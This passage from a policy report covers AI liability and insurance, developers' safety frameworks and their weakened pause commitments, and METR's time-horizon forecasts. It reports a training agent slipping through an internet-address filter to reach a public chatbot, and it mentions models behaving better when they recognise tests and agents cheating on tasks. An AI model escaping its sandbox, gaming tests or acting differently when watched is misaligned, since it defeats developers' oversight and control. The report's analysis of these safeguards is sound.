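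The real incentive is probably weaker, because the calculation assumes that victims would always win. If they could prove their case only half the time, the expected bill would fall to $0.25 billion. Reputation, the staff's conscience and the fear of regulation all strengthen the incentive without depending on a court. Stricter liability raises the chance that a victim wins, but it does not change *A*, and the company still cannot pay once it has nothing left.

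### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe can bankrupt them. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI, and for punitive damages when a company causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe. The company is still solvent at that point, so the court can charge it for the larger risk it ran.

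In the example, the developer would never pay $9.5 billion of the expected loss. If the same carelessness had a 50 per cent chance of causing a near miss first, a court would have to award $19 billion in punitive damages for each near miss to restore the full incentive. If the chance were 19 per cent, the award would have to be $50 billion, which is everything the developer has. At any lower chance, the developer could not pay enough to restore the full incentive. The method therefore suits dangers that give plenty of warning, and helps least with a model that causes no near misses before a disaster.

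American law would also have to change. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If the attack on Hugging Face cost the company a hypothetical $10 million, the usual ceiling would be about $90 million, far below the billions in the example. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld a much higher ratio partly because of the harm that might have followed. Someone with a compensable injury would still have to sue, and a judge would have to estimate how close the near miss came to catastrophe.

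### Compulsory insurance and a nuclear-style pool

Weil also proposes compulsory insurance. If the developer had to hold $200 billion of cover, victims could collect four times as much, and an accurately priced premium would be at least $2 billion, compared with an expected liability of $0.5 billion without the requirement. The insurer would be risking its own money, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. The rule would have an even larger effect on a start-up with a dangerous model and almost no assets, because liability alone barely deters such a company.

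It would be hard to find an insurer willing to sell the policy. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimated insured losses from natural catastrophes worldwide at $137 billion for 2024, and insurers that exclude claims over a shop's chatbot will not readily cover more than that for a single developer. Requiring less coverage, perhaps a few billion dollars, would be feasible and would help the victims of moderate accidents. However, an insurer that could not judge the risk might charge careful and careless developers the same premium, which would give them less reason to be careful than if they were uninsured.

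Nuclear power offers a model for covering larger losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American nuclear plant buys private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million, so operators have never had to make these shared contributions.

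In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues for adapting the American nuclear industry's liability system to frontier AI. Developers would bear strict but capped liability for the worst events and would have to carry insurance for it. Operators who share the cost of each other's accidents also have a reason to monitor each other's safety, and the nuclear industry set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island. AI companies currently learn about each other's incidents mostly from the news.

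A pool for AI would be smaller than the nuclear comparison implies, because there are more than 90 reactors but only about five frontier developers. If each of the five could pay at most $50 billion and paid all of it, victims of the trillion-dollar accident would receive a quarter of their losses. Because the developers use similar methods, they may also share a weakness, and an accident that ruined one could reduce the value of the others just when the pool needed their money. A cap far below what the companies could pay would give them less reason to be careful than ordinary liability does.

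Taxpayers or the victims would bear the remaining $750 billion. A government could charge developers in advance for carrying that risk, and a fair charge in this example would be $7.5 billion. To set the charge, officials would have to estimate the 1 per cent probability of an accident, and how much a given safeguard reduced it, before any such accident had happened. Those estimates would depend on the same evidence about dangerous capabilities that ex ante regulation needs.

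## AI companies' safety thresholds as a planning tool

Frontier developers already gather some of that evidence under safety frameworks they write themselves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. The frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a specified measure if a model reaches a specified capability.

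### How an if-then commitment works

The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it at set intervals. It also decides in advance which safeguard must be ready before a model has that capability. METR's list of common elements includes promises to halt development if a model gains the capability before the safeguard is ready, and to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

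Tying a safeguard to a test result suits a capability that is likely to come but hard to date. Suppose a company cannot tell whether its models will be able to help that novice in 2027 or in 2031. If it schedules the safeguard for 2029, it will be two years late or two years early. A test result can trigger the safeguard without the company having to predict the date.

A company needs enough warning to build a safeguard before a model reaches the danger level. If the safeguard takes 12 months to build and the company tests every 6 months, a model could pass the warning level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The company therefore has to set the warning level at least 18 months of progress below the danger level. When progress speeds up, models cross the same gap in less time, and a margin that used to be safe becomes too small.

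### Anthropic's policy in its current version

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. It covers four capabilities. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
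| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls, misuse testing and security | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves of the model become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection | A similar argument that holds even against well-funded teams |
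| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that can reach sensitive assets | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research, or doubling the pace of AI progress by doing so | Log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, test the models' alignment and publish the findings | Protection against hostile states and the company's own staff, and a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals |

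Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic held back Mythos in April because of its hacking ability, but hacking is not one of the four capabilities.

The threshold for automating research is the most precisely defined. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet it if the pace of AI progress doubled, automation plausibly explained much of the change, and the trend seemed likely to speed up further. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, they make a ninefold annual gain. Doubling the pace would produce two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

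Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out its evidence, safeguards and estimate of the remaining risk. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

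Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development continues. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but does not judge whether its decisions were right.

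### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Since April 2025 the framework has covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

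Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and designs its tests to raise an alert before a model reaches one. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, a risk that neither Anthropic's four thresholds nor OpenAI's three categories include.

### Promises that companies weakened or dropped

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the original September 2023 version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

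After a year, Anthropic listed four lapses in its compliance. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced an autonomy test without updating the policy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, the tests did not show that the model was a sixfold increase in scale away from the threshold, the safety margin the policy specified. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In October 2024 it extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. It also dropped the fixed margin because nobody could yet measure it with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but in both cases Anthropic relaxed a rule it had broken.

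Two smaller retreats followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, eight days before it first applied its next security standard to a model, it removed the requirement that the standard prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that outsiders were more likely to misuse one by getting around its filters.

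Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

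Anthropic now promises to delay only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the company has either clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. The promise therefore does not apply in a close race between secretive companies, which is the current situation among frontier developers.

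Its rivals had already made similar exceptions. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones. That April OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Each company's reasoning makes sense on its own, but none of them will pause if they all wait for the others to do so first.

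### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Before its shares began trading, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through successive versions of the company's prospectus. In an earlier amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in the version of 10 November it announced that it had. It based this conclusion on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. On 9 November, it had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have crossed the threshold by itself.

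The measurement was already close to the threshold in the summer. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. No one can measure the pace of AI research well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the threshold is less exact in practice than it looks on paper.

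Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if its safeguards were not ready, but version 3.4 requires no pause. Anthropic had already done some of the work it had planned for this point, including building an automated system to find ways round its own filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. But when it made the announcement, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and an if-then commitment should settle that kind of decision in advance.

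It is also unclear whether Anthropic must now commission an outside review. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that no current model does.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The company has promised a further policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

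### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's framework had its first serious test in August. On the 7th, the company disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. A model at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI slowed work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

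On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader stop. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This type of training rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, whereas Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training because of the attack and added security restrictions because of Astra.

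On that account, the written framework called for the restrictions on Astra but did not clearly call for the pause. It measures what a model can do and has no category for a model that escapes its developer's control.

OpenAI also tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These changes did not prevent another escape on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's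 *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI paused in September because of the escape, not because the model had reached a capability threshold. The escape had disproved an assumption behind OpenAI's safety argument, that the model could not reach the live internet.

OpenAI then changed how it trains models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides its controls between research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now takes place without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. These controls apply whether or not a model has reached a threshold, so they protect against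 a model whose abilities its developer has underestimated.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. A capability threshold marks the point at which a company needs stronger protection. In a safety case, the company has to show why its protection is sufficient, and reviewers can challenge each step of the argument.

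Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger of sabotage by its models through eight main claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that harm from their known faults is likely to be low, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Each claim has its own evidence, some of it divided into further claims. If researchers found that models often recognised tests and behaved better during them, they would know which claims to doubt, which would be much harder if the assessment relied on a single test score.

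Written safety assumptions were also useful after the September escape. OpenAI had recorded that the model could not reach the internet, so it could identify the failed assumption and had a reason to stop every run that relied on it. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Engineers know far less about how an AI model can fail than about how an aircraft's parts can fail, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that engineers did not foresee.

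Safety cases also share a weakness with developer-written thresholds. A company that wants to proceed can usually make a persuasive argument, so the method depends on reviewers who have the evidence and no stake in the outcome.

### Who checks the companies

METR comes closest to being such a reviewer. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was very low and found that the February report did not adequately support it. METR had seen non-public material. It assigns no score but judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also presents a pilot assessment of the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

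Anthropic can redact non-public information from METR's published reviews, although METR may disclose that Anthropic has done so. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an external review, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not ordered one for the August report.

Other assessors grade companies from the outside. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, averaging the marks of a panel of experts who reviewed evidence on 33 indicators. The same month, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored how well companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, and gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33 and Google DeepMind 20. These scores make companies easy to compare, but they mostly measure the quality of published policies and practices, so a company could score well with a strict framework that it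 quietly broke.

Even careful outsiders can fail to notice that a safeguard does not work. Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had promised the right safeguard but had not noticed that part of it was missing.

### Whether voluntary frameworks can hold until law arrives

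Supporters of voluntary frameworks can point to their speed. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra the day after it identified the danger, faster than any legislature could act. GovAI also describes the frameworks as a foundation for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

There is also good evidence that competition erodes these thresholds, much of it from the companies. Anthropic cited competition when it removed its promise to pause. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Companies that want a federal law to replace state rules have an interest in making that argument, but it matches how they have revised their own policies.

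AI companies have followed their safety frameworks most reliably when doing so took little effort or time. They have published reports, added filters and paused training for up to two weeks, though OpenAI put its largest run on hold for longer. They have weakened their most demanding commitment, to stop for as long as necessary while competitors continue. A government planning for 2035 can reasonably expect companies to test their models and share some of the results, but should not count on any one company to hold back alone.

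California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, but OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they meet their legal duties in documents separate from their main safety policies. A court might therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both want rules that would bind their rivals too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a plan under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going past agreed limits, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the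 check. If developers decide both themselves, they will have the same reasons to be lenient as when they wrote their own frameworks.

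## Capability measurements and forecasts

A developer setting a warning level 18 months of progress below a danger level needs a unit of progress and an estimate of its speed, and so does a ministry deciding how often to review an AI law. The best-known unit is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people.

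### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success *p* from the task's length *t*. It can be written as:

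*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, *p* is one half, so *H* is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter. The method works only if the time humans take on a task is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

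A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which an agent succeeds about half the time on average. It is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A business that knew which tasks fell into the first group could rely on the model for those tasks far more than the 50 per cent figure implies.

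### The latest values and their errors

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 last eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate.

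The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. If a model passes nearly everything, the results no longer show where its success rate drops to half. Since May, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

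METR can still tell that one new model is better than another. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers (METR, 2026), but converting that step into a trustworthy number of hours is much harder.

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizon itself. METR's first estimate was about seven months for 2019 to 2024, and its January revision gave about 4.3 months for the period since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR overstates every task's length by the same factor, all the horizons rise by that factor and the doubling time stays the same.

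Some errors affect the slope of the trend. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered time horizons by up to 20 per cent for recent models but changed them less for earlier models. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also distort the trend.

### The planner's formula

If the doubling time *d* stays constant, the time *t* needed for the horizon to grow from *H0* to *H1* is:

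*t* = *d* × log2(*H1*/*H0*)

Going from 8-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, roughly a month of full-time work, takes 4.4 doublings. That would take about 18 months if task length doubles every four months, and about 31 months if it doubles every seven. The result depends as much on the starting task length as on the doubling time. The table applies the formula to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, using METR's central estimate and both ends of its confidence interval.

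| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at four months per doubling | Date at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | May 2027 | May 2028 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |

A planner who quoted only the middle row would hide a range of two and a half years.

The formula also assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without that assumption. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. As models passed quickly through this easier range, progress would have looked faster than it was. Above 30 minutes, where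 current models' horizons fall, each doubling added roughly the same difficulty.

It is also unclear which *H1* to choose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is trying to predict when AI could replace a company's human programmers. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had cut the required 80 per cent horizon from three years to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). At a four-month doubling time, that change of opinion alone brings the date forward by about six months.

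### What the extrapolation leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check, whereas most jobs are messier. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. It also found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when software checked it automatically. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

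In November, OpenAI published figures from its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. On this evidence, the 50 per cent horizon for OpenAI's own work, meaning the task length at which agents succeed half the time, was a few hours, well below the 12 hours that METR measured for an older model in February.

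The gap is much larger at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the METR trend implied an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because Naam converted scores on a general index of AI ability into hours. Tasks that nobody could complete as set also distort the comparison. If they made up a fifth of the work, an agent would struggle to reach 80 per cent at any task length. But an employer has to deal with those tasks too, so Naam's figures are a better guide to unsupervised use than METR's.

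METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. If *b* in the curve were 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of three hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about seven minutes. A company whose staff check every result can use the 50 per cent horizon, but a hospital that wants an agent to work unsupervised needs something closer to the 99 per cent horizon.

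Adoption takes longer still, since organisations have to buy the tools, reorganise the work and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but annual economic growth of only 2.5 per cent.

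These three omissions make the formula's forecasts too optimistic about practical use. AI that does AI research could shorten *d*, which would make progress faster than the formula predicts. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up on that one task.

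METR also assessed Anthropic as a whole. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the 4.4 doublings would take nine months instead of 18. But Epoch AI found measured acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so work that depends on judgement may not speed up as much.

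### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2022, 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about threats to humanity and about nearer events that would show how accurate they were. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

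| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Participants were too optimistic about other technologies, so they did not simply underestimate all change. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the resolved questions, neither individual forecasters nor the group's median beat a formula that extended the existing trend. This is the best evidence for using the doubling-time calculation over short periods, although slow-moving variables made it easy for the formula to outperform people.

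AI researchers have also revised their forecasts sharply. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In a survey of 2,778 researchers a year later, that date was 2047. The accuracy of these forecasts cannot be checked yet, but a 13-year shift between surveys one year apart makes them a weak basis for a budget.

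Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI too. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included dated predictions that its authors later graded in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that quantitative progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace:

- They predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 per cent.
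- They expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.
- They expected the leading developer to be worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.

The combined figure depends on the method chosen, and averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent. Time horizons were graded as advancing at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published path, which contained an error. A separate survey of forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting a score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025 when the actual score was 81. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenues, expecting about half the actual amount.

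The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates back during 2025 and brought them forward in April 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast it for 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred at under 4 per cent. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a government that had set its timetable by the August forecast would already be revising that timetable.

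### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry staff and policy researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report median forecasts from 339 experts that in 2030 AI will use 7 per cent of US electricity, assist in 18 per cent of American work hours and provide daily companionship to 15 per cent of adults. Aigazine puts the current share of work hours at 4.1 per cent and reports that the experts expect AI to use 12 per cent of US electricity by 2040. These figures do not cover 2035, but a straight line between the 2030 and 2040 electricity forecasts gives 9.5 per cent.

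A median does not show how much the panel disagrees. Aigazine reports that disagreement between experts accounts for 51 per cent of the variance in their forecasts. The experts were also asked what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the "rapid" progress scenario, in which AI outperforms people at software engineering. Aigazine reports the result, 23 per cent, as the chance of that scenario, which is a different measure.

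Other groups' forecasts differ more widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast in February 2026 was a 25 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that both dates had moved two years later within a year, and that the site's definition of AGI includes robotics. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If they are right, the panel's forecast of 18 per cent of work hours in 2030 will be far too low unless adoption is extremely slow. An average of these forecasts would not help an employment ministry much, because it would describe a future that few of the forecasters expect.

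### Decisions the numbers can support

A capability trend is most useful for deciding how often to reassess. At a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows about threefold in a year and 35-fold in three years. At four months, it grows eightfold in a year and more than 500-fold in three. At either rate, a legislature that lists particular capabilities in a rule should have officials review the list at least every year.

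The same reasoning applies to work with a long lead time. A regulator that needs two years to recruit and train model evaluators should start now, because most of the dates in the table fall before it would be ready. A hospital can use the trend to justify a shorter software contract, or a right to leave a ten-year contract early. But it needs results from its own patients' records and staff before it removes human checks, since success on METR's coding tasks is weak evidence of how a system will perform with them.

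These numbers do not justify putting a fixed date for a capability's arrival in a statute, and they cannot give a detailed picture of 2035. If the time horizon grows for nine years from 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches about 265 working years at the slower rate and about 800,000 at the faster one. METR has no tasks that long to test, and a ministry could not use either figure to predict which jobs or services will exist. A duty that starts when a model passes a test needs no date, provided the test still works.

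Planners also need forecasts that can't be extrapolated from a trend, such as whether a law will pass or what effect it will have. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who predicted AI's capabilities well mostly failed to predict politics, geopolitics and culture, which increasingly shape how AI develops. AI may help with some of these forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but counts conditional questions among the remaining challenges. A legislator choosing between two bills needs conditional forecasts of what would happen under each.

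Forecasts of catastrophe are even weaker. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. A government therefore cannot settle a dispute about extreme risk by relying only on the forecasters who correctly predicted last year's benchmark results.

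## Scenarios and simulation exercises

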